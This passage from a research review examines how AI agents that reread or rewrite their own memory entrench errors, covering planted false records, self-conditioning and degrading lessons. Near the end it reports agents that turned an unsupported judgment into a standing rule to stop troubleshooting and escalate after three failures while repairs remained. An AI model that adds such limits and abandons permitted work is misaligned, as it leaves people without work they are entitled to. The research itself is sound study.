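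He and colleagues therefore compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measured using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than always answering 50 percent when the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse when it was around 0.04. Their evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy comes only from forecasting. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy, and the forum questions have no correct answers to check against.

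The Martingale Score would also give a perfect result to a model that never changes its mind, because if every change in belief is zero, the slope is zero too. A saturated filter would pass this test but fail the innovation test as soon as the temperature moved. The score also describes a pattern across many questions, so it can't identify a particular bad note. The experiments covered only reasoning from information the models already had, without any search for new evidence. DeepSeek R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. Many newer models have similar training, so the averages may not apply to them.

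A faulty update rule can still make good predictions. In *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two rules for tracking a hidden state that occasionally switches, one exact and one simplified. They proved that as switches become rarer, the largest gap between the rules' log-odds grows without limit, yet the probabilities they assign to the states converge. For example, log-odds of 10 and 20 are far apart but correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998. The proof covers a fixed number of states, and the paper's training experiments did not establish the same result for learned models.

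Such a gap is hard to detect while nothing changes, because both beliefs predict almost the same observations, but it can matter after a switch. If each contrary observation lowers the log-odds by 2, the first belief returns to even odds after five observations and the second after ten. An agent with the second belief would therefore need twice as many successful calls to change its mind about an exchange-rate service that has just recovered. The theorem averages over periods in which a switch is unlikely, so it gives these delays little weight.

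## Experiments on agents that reread their own records

When a filter rereads its own estimate, it becomes surer of the estimate but doesn't change it. A language model may answer differently depending on which of its old records it happens to read, so the same loop can also move the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with a very simple agent that answers one question 150 times from an append-only store. In one version, the question is the third-quarter revenue of an invented company, Palgrove Dynamics. The true figure is 28.35 million and the planted false one is 28.36 million. Each step goes as follows:

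1. The software draws eight records at random from the store.
2. The model reads them and answers the question. The prompt neither gives the true figure nor warns of errors.
3. The software adds the answer to the store as a new record.

In the main experiment the store starts with ten records, nine of them false, and ends with 160. Let *n* be the number of records and *f* the share that is false. Each new record changes the share to:

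new *f* = *f* + (*x* − *f*)/(*n* + 1)

Here *x* is 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true. This is the constant-state filter's update, with a gain of 1/(*n* + 1). The first answer has a weight of 1/11 and the last a weight of 1/160, so the store saturates as the filter does. Unlike the filter, the agent double counts, because it produces *x* from records it has already counted.

### The copy function and its threshold

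Chen and colleagues describe the model's part in the loop with a copy function, *γ*(*φ*), which is the chance that the model gives a false answer when a fraction *φ* of the records it has just read is false. They measured it by counting answers during the runs. The table shows the results for three of their five models.

| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
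| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma's copy function is almost a step function. When six of the eight records are false, Gemma usually gives the true answer, but when seven are false, it nearly always gives the false one. It isn't obvious why a model would give the answer found in two records rather than the one found in six when the company doesn't exist. It may favor the most recent records, for example.

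A falsehood tends to spread from a nearly clean store only if the model repeats a lone false record more than one time in eight. Suppose one record out of *n* is false. It is among the eight drawn with probability 8/*n*, so the next answer is false with probability (8/*n*) × *γ*(1/8), assuming that the model never invents the falsehood. On average the false share grows if this probability is more than the current share, 1/*n*, which means *γ*(1/8) must be more than 1/8. If *γ*(1/8) is less than 1/8, the false share shrinks on average. With *k* records drawn at each step, the threshold is 1/*k*.

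The threshold applies only near the clean end. Starting from nine false records in ten, Gemma's measured copy function gives these chances for the next answer:

| Records in the store | False share | Chance that the next answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| 9 false, 1 true (start) | 90% | 94% |
| 10 false, 1 true | 91% | 95% |
| 9 false, 2 true | 82% | 51% |
| 9 false, 3 true | 75% | 28% |
| 9 false, 4 true | 69% | 17% |

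(*These chances are worked out here from the published copy function and the number of ways to draw eight records.*)

A single true answer at the start lowers the chance of a false answer from 94 percent to 51 percent, because the agent can then draw two true records together. If the first answers are false, the agent soon becomes unlikely to draw the only true record. When it draws eight records, the chance that the true one is among them is 80 percent in a store of ten but 5 percent in a store of 160.

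Two of Gemma's runs followed these paths. In both, the agent drew seven false records at the first step. In one run, it gave the true answer at that step and the next, and its store ended up 7 percent false. In the other, it gave a false answer at the first step, never gave the true one in 150 steps, and its store ended up 99.4 percent false.

### Nearly clean or nearly all false

Chen and colleagues ran five models on 44 invented topics each. Each run started with 90 percent of the stored records false. Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with at most 31 percent of the store false, 173 ended with at least 51 percent false, and only 8 fell in between. The first two groups averaged 16 and 95 percent. Only 18 runs ended within ten points of the overall mean of 79 percent, so the mean was a poor guide to any single run. In an earlier set of 15 runs, the change in the false share after the first few answers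 predicted the final outcome in 12, and waiting until step 30 didn't improve the prediction.

The runs split into two groups because the copy function is nonlinear, so a model can follow seven false records but reject six. Double counting alone doesn't produce this split. If a model copied falsehoods exactly in proportion to what it read, the store would behave like a Pólya urn, in which each draw adds another ball of the same colour. Starting from nine false records in ten, fewer than one such run in ten thousand would end with less than 31 percent of the store false. A linear filter doesn't split this way either. Its gains don't depend on its measurements, so a small early difference in them never changes how it weights later ones.

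Nonlinear filters come closer. In the IBM engineers' spacecraft simulations, a filter nearly recovered from one starting error but did not recover from a moderately larger one.

It is less clear how much of the split is due to luck. Each of the 44 topics had its own company and false figure, and differences between topics account for 58 percent of the variation in the final share, while differences between models account for only 6 percent. The runs started with the same numbers of true and false records, but the text of those records differed, and some falsehoods may be easier for models to copy than others.

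Chen and colleagues tested whether the copy function was enough to explain the results by replacing the model with a random device that gave false answers at the measured rates. When the rates came from only three topics, the simulation missed the share of mostly false runs by 28 percentage points on average. With rates from half of the 44 topics, it predicted the share for the other half to within 7 or 8 points. The copy function seems to describe a model well only when measured on many topics.

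A mostly false store still contained the information needed to correct it, but the agent no longer answered consistently. In a separate test, four models answered from stores that were 90 percent false. A single answer was right 13 to 23 percent of the time, but at least one of eight answers, each from a new random draw, was right in 63 to 75 percent of cases.

### Stronger models and real facts

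Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half of the runs with frontier models would end with a mostly false store. They tested two frontier models that newer ones have since overtaken, again starting with nine false records in ten. The store ended mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, compared with 30 of 44 with Gemma. Greater general ability therefore gave no protection here.

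Even when only one in ten of the starting records was false, 10 of Gemma's 20 runs ended with mostly false records, and this rose to 15 of 20 when five in ten were false.

Models were much less likely to adopt falsehoods about real facts than about invented ones. Chen and colleagues tested 36 places from Wikidata and their capitals, using another real capital as the false answer. Two models made 360 runs from each starting point. When nine in ten of the starting records were false, about 17 percent of the runs ended mostly false, compared with 76 percent for the same two models on invented facts. When one in ten was false, about 5 percent of the runs on real facts ended mostly false. The better a model knew a capital beforehand, the less it copied the records. When all eight records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the capitals they knew least and 41 percent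 for those they knew best. Many of an agent's notes concern things its model can't have learned in training, such as whether a particular service was working on Monday, so the results on invented facts may be the better guide for those notes.

The 1/8 threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of the 360 real-fact runs that began with one false record in ten. But predicting a fall every time could have been correct for as many as 341 runs, since most ended clean and at least 19 ended with a larger false share than they began with. Chen and colleagues also measured the copying rate in the same runs it was meant to predict. The result supports the arithmetic of the loop, but forecasting a new agent's behaviour would require measuring its copying rate first.

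A similar calculation based on average drift failed for stores that started 90 percent false. It predicted that the false share would fall for four of the five models, but each of those four ended with a mostly false store in more than two-thirds of its runs.

### The effect of the retrieval rule

Drawing records at random simplifies the mathematics, but many memory systems retrieve the records whose text is most similar to the question. Chen and colleagues compared the two retrieval rules using two models and ten topics.

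| Retrieval rule | Mostly false at the end, from 10% false | Mostly false at the end, from 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 53% | 93% |
| Most similar to the question | 3% | 100% |

Ranking records by similarity to the question, instead of drawing them at random, made agents much safer when they started with clean records but left them unable to recover when they started with bad ones. The question doesn't contain the answer, so a record that gives 28.35 million and one that gives 28.36 million can't be told apart by their similarity scores. In a preliminary check, ranking returned the same eight records at each of 59 successive steps, whereas random draws never repeated a set. An agent that keeps reading the same eight records tends to keep giving the same answer, so the initial majority answer persists.

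The random draw acts a little like process noise in a filter, because it keeps giving the minority account another chance. It does this whether that account is true or false, which may be why it helps after a bad start but does harm after a good one.

### Four attempts to control the loop

The first intervention added true records from outside the loop, as if the agent had checked a reliable source. Chen and colleagues placed the same number of checks at the beginning of a run, spread them evenly, or placed them at the end. The table shows how many runs ended mostly false, with 15 runs in each cell. Without checks, 47 percent of runs ended mostly false.

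| Checks in 150 steps | At the beginning | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Forty-five late checks did not help by this measure. One reason is that true records are diluted in a larger store. If 90 percent of the records are false, adding fifteen true ones lowers that share to 36 percent in a store of ten, but only to 82 percent in a store of 145. The other reason is feedback, because a true record that arrives early has more chances to produce true answers. The 47 percent baseline came from only three topics and was unusually low, since 79 percent of the 220 later runs ended mostly false. But the three schedules ranked in the same order when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule, using 45 or more checks.

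Early measurements have no such advantage in a filter. The agent's feedback gives early checks their advantage, but only if the fact being checked stays the same. If the true revenue figure changed halfway through a run, the early checks would have filled the store with an outdated answer. None of these experiments included such a change, so they are much better evidence about double counting than about how well a saturated agent can track changing facts.

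The second intervention was a consistency gate, which admitted an answer to the store only if it agreed with the majority of the records just retrieved. It helped all five models when the store started mostly true and hurt all five when it started mostly false. In a later test with three models and seven new topics, the stores ended on average 73, 75 and 93 percent false without the gate, and more than 99 percent false for all three models with it. The gate removes the differences between models because it blocks the answers that go against the majority. An innovation gate on a filter can do similar harm, but it at least compares the filter's prediction with an outside measurement.

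In the third experiment, the agent's own previous answer replaced one of the eight retrieved records. From a mostly true start, this seemed to help or make no difference in four of the five models, but the result varied across the three topics. From a mostly false start, it had no consistent effect.

In the fourth, each record carried a label showing its source. Chen and colleagues expected the labels to reduce contamination, but only two of the five models improved. The copying rate fell from 0.80 to 0.22 in one model and rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in another. The labels mattered only when they were related to whether the record was true, and here they mostly weren't, because an agent's own answers are right about as often as the records it reads. Scrambled labels also did harm, leading to stores that were 86 percent false, which is closer to the result with misleading labels than to the midpoint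 between misleading and accurate ones.

A filter can discount overlapping estimates with covariance intersection, but a language model has to infer how to treat a record labeled "written by the agent", and these models didn't do so reliably.

### What Chen and colleagues withdrew

Chen and colleagues graded 87 of their own claims and marked 37 of them as withdrawn, failed, corrected, undecidable or limited. The first 15 runs, on three topics, split eight to seven between the two outcomes. With 44 topics, the split was 39 to 173, with 8 runs in between. They also withdrew a claim that interventions do the most damage to the models best at cleaning the store unaided. The model they had thought cleanest ended at 15 percent false on the first three topics and at 73 percent on seven new ones.

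They had explained the early decision by the shrinking weight of each new record, but their own calculation showed that this could not be the full explanation. For the first 49 steps, the remaining answers still carry enough combined weight to move the store from any share to any other, yet most runs seem to have chosen a side by the third answer. They also expected larger starting stores to give less scattered results, because averaging over more records normally reduces scatter. Going from 10 to 80 starting records should have reduced the spread by a factor of 2.8, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.07. They suspect that successive answers are correlated in some way that their equations leave out.

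The experiments also leave out much of what real agents do. The store holds one fact, the agent adds one record per step, and it never deletes or rewrites anything. The agent also can't act on its belief, so it can't avoid the evidence that would correct that belief.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

An agent also rereads its own output within a single task, because its earlier answers stay in the prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. On each turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

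Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on. To separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of the model's earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

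Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, performed almost perfectly on turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Explicit reasoning made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct answers. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Their training, which rewards success at the task, could also have weakened the habit of continuing a pattern. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step wasn't enough. Telling it to check its previous total also failed, because the checks used up the prompt and contained mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns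 did help, much as a finite window helps a filter, but this task needs nothing older than the last total.

Self-conditioning resembles double counting in that old output influences new output. But in a linear filter, an error in the estimate may persist or grow without making later measurements noisier. In an agent, the model that made the mistake also processes the next observation, so the mistake can make new evidence less reliable.

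Later experiments partly confirm the effect in agents. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused the agent partway through a task and inserted failed actions and error messages into its history, without changing the simulated house. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, and accounted for about two-thirds of the loss with three insertions. The failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, a real but modest effect.

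For newer models, Wang and colleagues give only correlations. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5 percent of ALFWorld runs without errors and 33.3 percent of those with at least one, but difficult tasks cause both errors and failure. *Pigeonholing* (2026) includes a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports that wrong answers in earlier turns can mislead models even on problems where they were confident at first. In its spatial reasoning test, Sonnet 4.6 tended to do well on the same problems with and without the wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.52). For the older GPT-4.1, the correlation was weak, at 0.13. These correlations don't measure how much accuracy the models lost.

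Errors can also become more common when there are no earlier errors to copy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed Qwen3 models through runs of up to 400 steps and counted only steps with an error-free history. On one machine, the error rate for one rule rose from 0.1 percent before step 200 to 1.3 percent afterwards, and it rose by a similar amount on a second machine. This is weak evidence, with only five late errors on each machine, but it is a reason not to blame every late failure on self-conditioning.

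In Wang and colleagues' experiment, deleting one failure from the history raised the success rate by 2 to 2.5 points. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models often repeat a call that they have just seen fail. But deleting the failed call can also backfire, because it returns the model to exactly the situation that led to the call, and a model that always picks its most likely action will then make the same call again. Replacing the call with a short description of the error, which keeps the diagnosis without the text the model might copy, removed 76 percent of the measured effect.

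Deletion is even riskier when the mistake has changed something outside the prompt. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the record of an action separately from its lasting consequences, and its title gives the main result. If an agent has overwritten the file of exchange rates with wrong figures, removing that step from its history leaves them in the file, and the agent no longer has a reason to distrust them.

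## Experiments on rewriting experience into lessons

The agents in the previous section never changed a record after writing it. Many memory systems instead have a model condense records into lessons, then revise the lessons as new records arrive. A Kalman filter reaches the same estimate whether it processes its measurements one at a time or all at once. Zhang and colleagues tested whether written lessons have this property and found that they don't.

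### One pass or many updates

The researchers used several existing test environments, including household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld, online shopping in WebShop and everyday phone-style apps in AppWorld. They also built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of puzzles made of paired coloured grids. For each puzzle, the model writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects (such as "the largest") with an operation (such as "recolour"), so the researchers know which puzzles belong together. In many of the runs the model also received a correct solution to each puzzle, so errors in the records can't explain any bad lessons from those runs.

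In the one-pass condition, a model writes lessons from the whole pool of records at once. In the streamed condition, it gets the same records in small batches and updates its lessons after each batch. On ALFWorld, success rates were 17 to 38 percentage points lower with streamed lessons than with one-pass lessons.

Streamed lessons usually helped at first. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates of four records each, then declined through the hundredth update, sometimes falling below the score without memory. In WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

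In the paper's main result, GPT-5.4 was retested on 19 puzzles it had solved without memory. After ten rounds of streamed updates on the same puzzles, with correct solutions supplied, it solved 10 of them, compared with 18 using one-pass lessons. (The abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate, but in the data that is roughly the share GPT-5.4 still solved.) The difference persisted but was smaller over ten repetitions, with average solve rates of 55.8 percent for streamed lessons and 70.0 percent for one-pass lessons.

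The fall from 100 percent probably overstates the damage. Zhang and colleagues picked these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, but it solves many such puzzles only some of the time. A fresh run without memory would probably have missed some too. A second test, on 33 puzzles, includes a measured baseline. Each epoch is one pass through the puzzles.

| Memory | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
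|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after 1 epoch | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 |

The 33 in the first row is true by design, because the puzzles were selected for GPT-5.4's success on them without memory. The averages are better evidence. The drop after one epoch is within the normal variation between runs of about five points, but the drop after ten epochs is four times that variation.

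Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the loss in accuracy. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic prompt optimiser recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 percent, with a prompt that included an instruction to treat the stored strategy "only as a tentative hint". In filter terms, this is covariance inflation, because the lessons stay the same but the model gives them less weight relative to the evidence in front of it.

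### Agents that manage their own memory

A fixed procedure for updating lessons might be the problem, so Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage memory without one. Each model ran inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, at its highest reasoning setting, and could inspect, revise or delete anything it had stored. The table gives accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
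|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked by step 128. Two ended below their starting level, GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. Some decline from the peak is expected, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Each puzzle is worth two points, and GPT-5.5's peak is only one puzzle above its score without memory. Luck is less likely to explain the 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, and these results don't show whether they manage their notes better.

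The same caution applies to the paper's wider survey of seven published memory systems. Each declined from its peak in at least one setting, but a drop measured from a peak can't be negative, so the small drops mean little. Large drops, such as one system's 50-point fall on AppWorld when running on GPT-5.4-mini, are harder to dismiss.

### What in the update does the damage

An update can go wrong in at least three ways. The model can lose information when it first turns an episode into a lesson, earlier lessons can influence how it reads the new episode, or it can damage earlier lessons by rewriting them. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 puzzles in the same order, one at a time, under different restrictions on what it could see or do at each update. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles.

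| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 percent without any memory, so even the worst procedure helped slightly. But that procedure produced only about an eighth of the improvement that the raw episodes made possible.

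How much of the loss comes from rewriting depends on the comparison. Banning rewriting alone gained 20.8 points, while banning both rewriting and deleting gained 6.8, which is no more than the typical variation between runs of the default procedure. Deletion was evidently useful, and a model that can neither rewrite nor delete has to keep its bad lessons. The three middle rows seem to be single runs, so differences of a few points between them are weak evidence.

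The theory of double counting predicts the 20-point gain from hiding earlier lessons, because a model that can see those lessons partly restates them in each new one instead of relying on the new episode. The theory also predicts that seeing them does less harm when there are fewer updates. When the puzzles were grouped into batches of eight, which cut the number of updates from 400 to 50, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped.

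With batches of eight, hiding earlier lessons seemed to hurt. The model scored 52 percent after 100 puzzles with the lessons hidden and 60 percent with them visible, then 56 and 58 percent after 200 puzzles. These gaps amount to four puzzles and one, so they could be chance. Still, a model may well gain from seeing its old lessons, because it can avoid duplicates and tell where new material belongs, whereas a filter can never gain from rereading its own estimate as new evidence. With batches of eight, the model that couldn't see its lessons accumulated nearly five times as many entries and eventually overran its context window. This complicates the result for single puzzles too, since hiding the lessons probably left more detail in the store as well as more independent lessons.

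Two of the other results have no counterpart in filter theory. Rewriting did damage, and deletion helped even though the rules of the puzzles never changed, whereas a filter does best with full memory when the state is constant. Deletion presumably helped because some of the lessons were already wrong when the model wrote them.

### Losses at the first summary

Accuracy was still 6.6 points lower than with raw episodes even when the model couldn't see or rewrite earlier lessons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to compression error, the information lost when a model first condenses an episode. Filter theory doesn't cover this loss, because a Kalman filter with the right model loses no information when it summarises its data.

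The 6.6 points are weak evidence on their own, though. The raw episodes in that comparison contained program code. When Zhang and colleagues kept the episodes but expressed the solutions in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4 percent, almost the same as with the hidden lessons. The loss might therefore come from replacing code with prose. On ALFWorld, the "raw" episodes were themselves structured summaries of one run each, and GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 91 percent of tasks with those, compared with 52 percent without memory and 57 to 75 percent with three systems that distilled lessons across runs. Summarising a single episode evidently needn't be ruinous. (AppWorld gave a more mixed picture, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing best on distilled lessons.)

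*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of errors at the first step. It examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A judge model traced 52 percent of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and the most common fault was that the item itself was wrong. In one system, a model drew up to three lessons from each run separately and never revised them, so neither rewriting nor earlier lessons could have caused the errors in its lessons. Wrong items still accounted for 15 of that system's 62 failures, probably because each run is labelled only as a success or a failure and the model has to guess which of the many actions in the run mattered.

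Those lessons still helped overall. They raised the average score across eight sets of tasks from 79.5 to 87.0, and giving the agent access to the runs behind them raised it further, to 90.2. The share of previously solved tasks that the agent now failed dropped from 6.5 to 4.5 percent. When Lee and colleagues reran an agent with no memory, it failed 9.7 percent of such tasks, which shows that much of the apparent regression is noise.

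Failed runs are particularly easy to misread. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that turned an unsupported judgment into a standing instruction. One such instruction was to stop troubleshooting and escalate after three unsuccessful explanations, even when repairs were still available. The exchange-rate agent behaved similarly when it gave up after three timeouts.

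### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues found three recurring faults in the stored lessons. One is wrong grouping, where a model merges episodes that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families and ended with a single lesson. It was to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, keep only what lies inside it and hollow that out. A later puzzle required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that solved all ten test grids when it had no memory, but with the lesson it wrote one that looked for a frame and solved none.

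Being forced to generalise at every update seems to be part of the problem. A model that could choose between storing an episode and writing a lesson eventually collected examples of all six families, but only after 568 examples. A model that must write a lesson after every eight examples has to generalise long before then.

The second fault is that rewriting can drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. In an ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano repeatedly rewrote a good set of lessons that GPT-5.4 had written. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light up the target with a desk lamp, which applied to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. This advice had displaced the useful distinction that cooling or cleaning an object is usually simpler than heating it. The largest of three models that used these lessons completed 41 tasks with the original set, 22 with the rewritten set, and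 19 with no memory.

One such lesson hurt performance in an experiment on WebShop. Zhang and colleagues removed one of eight stored workflows and changed nothing else. The workflow was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no stopping point. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 181 times over 50 shopping tasks, down from 421, and its perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14. GPT-5-mini's perfect purchases rose from 18 to 23. Each figure comes from a single run.

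The third fault, overfitting, appears when the stream of experience is too narrow. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, a model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A lesson from ALFWorld described the task of heating something and putting it away in terms of a mug and a cabinet, although the tasks also involve other objects and places.

In these experiments, batches that mixed different kinds of task produced worse lessons, and the store filled up with confidently worded statements that had never been true. These failures differ somewhat from catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, in which learning new tasks erases old ones and mixing tasks usually reduces the damage.

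### Confidence that outlives its content

Some memory systems attach something like a reported variance to their lessons. ExpeL, an older system, keeps a list of rules and counts votes for each. In a run that Zhang and colleagues traced, the top rule began with 28 votes and gave specific advice on using one object to examine another. After 80 updates, it had 46 votes and had become a general preference for simple actions. After 200, it had 99 votes and advised the agent to prioritise actions that advance its current subgoal, which any agent does anyway. Every edit added a vote, even when it replaced the idea, so the count rose as the rule lost its content, much as a diverging filter's reported variance shrinks while its estimate gets worse.

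Counting only independent lessons would be more sensible, but the count still wouldn't measure whether a guideline is true. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system at IBM that records how many separately derived lessons support each guideline. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it received five items, concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest. Many episodes had led to this guideline, and they all had the same gap. The first version of the software also counted a lesson twice whenever the model listed it twice in a merge.

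### Context collapse

Rewriting can also do its damage in a single step, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They followed a system that rewrote its entire memory at every step on AppWorld. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. After the next rewrite, the memory held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent that the model achieved with no memory.

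Zhang and colleagues observed a similar collapse on ALFWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one, cutting the text from about 48,500 characters to 1,960. After the merge, three models of different sizes that used the memory completed 6, 10 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, and the largest model had the biggest drop. All three still did better than with no memory, so this collapse was less complete than the one on AppWorld.

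An engineer who restarts a filter sets its reported variance high so that new measurements quickly outweigh the starting estimate. The surviving lesson was presented as a single loop for every kind of task, with no similar mark of uncertainty, so an agent reading it would have had no reason to trust it less than the 50 lessons it replaced.

The remedy in *Agentic Context Engineering* is to store the memory as separate items. A model proposes small additions and ordinary software merges them, so no single call can wipe out the whole store. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, generalizes this principle, arguing that an update should affect only the queries that retrieve the part that changed. Separate items protect against sudden collapse, but the Agentic Context Engineering system still fell 50 points from its peak on AppWorld in the later survey.

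How lessons are merged may matter more than whether they are merged. In the IBM system, a model merges two lessons only if following one is equivalent to following the other, and the software carries everything else over unchanged. This reduced 290 lessons to 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson. With all 191, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3 percent of AppWorld test tasks, up from 79.8 percent without memory. An earlier version asked for a short list of highly relevant rules. Jayaram and colleagues say the twelve it produced read well, but these rules raised the completion rate only to 82.7 percent. The weaker gpt-oss-120b, however, did better with fewer guidelines, rising from 39.9 percent to 51.2 percent with all 199 of its guidelines and to 55.4 percent with a selection of about 29. The system built its guidelines once in this test and didn't update them, so the results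 don't contradict the decline that Zhang and colleagues found under repeated updates.

### Error reproduction

Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough to get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. Applied to the exchange-rate agent, it would go like this:

1. The agent stores the lesson that the rates service is broken and that it should use the saved file.
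2. On Tuesday it follows the lesson, and the record of that day shows it reading the file and finishing its report.
3. Someone deletes the lesson but leaves the record.
4. A model summarises Tuesday's record, without ever having seen the lesson, and writes that the saved file is a reliable source of rates.

The new lesson contains the old error, although no text passed directly from the old lesson to the new one. The chance of this at a given summary is the product of three probabilities: that the model summarises a record shaped by a faulty lesson, that it then writes a faulty lesson, and that the system stores the result. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the chance would be 10 percent. This is the chance for a single summary, so it doesn't determine whether errors multiply over time.

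Evidence that the loop operates in practice is thin. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents scored at least 5 points lower on the tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. But agents may retrieve both a lesson and its descendant mainly for hard tasks, which would make both look harmful even if neither was wrong. The researchers present the result only as an association.

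### Guidance discarded after use

Their proposed design, Anti-Persistence, stores episodes and outcomes but never lessons. For each new task, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the ten most similar past tasks in a log and checks which ways of using memory worked for them.
2. It chooses one of four modes: read past episodes as they are, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures.
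3. It retrieves up to five suitable episodes and, except in the first mode, writes guidance for the task at hand.
4. It attempts the task, stores the episode and the outcome, and discards the guidance.

When choosing a mode, the agent gives slightly less weight to older outcomes, by a factor of 0.998 per entry in the log, which is a mild form of fading memory. It also adds a bonus to modes it has rarely tried. If two of the ten similar tasks used a given mode, its score rises by 0.54, and if four did, by 0.38, on a scale where a success counts for about 1. This counters the problem of avoided actions, because the agent will try again a mode that failed early on. However, the bonus applies only to how the agent uses its memory, so it gives the agent no particular reason to retry a tool it has stopped using.

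Wang and colleagues compared this design with memories that held only episodes, only lessons or both. Three models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over three repetitions. Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes reflections on its failures, did best on average among the other systems.

| Test and model | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
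|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 31B | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
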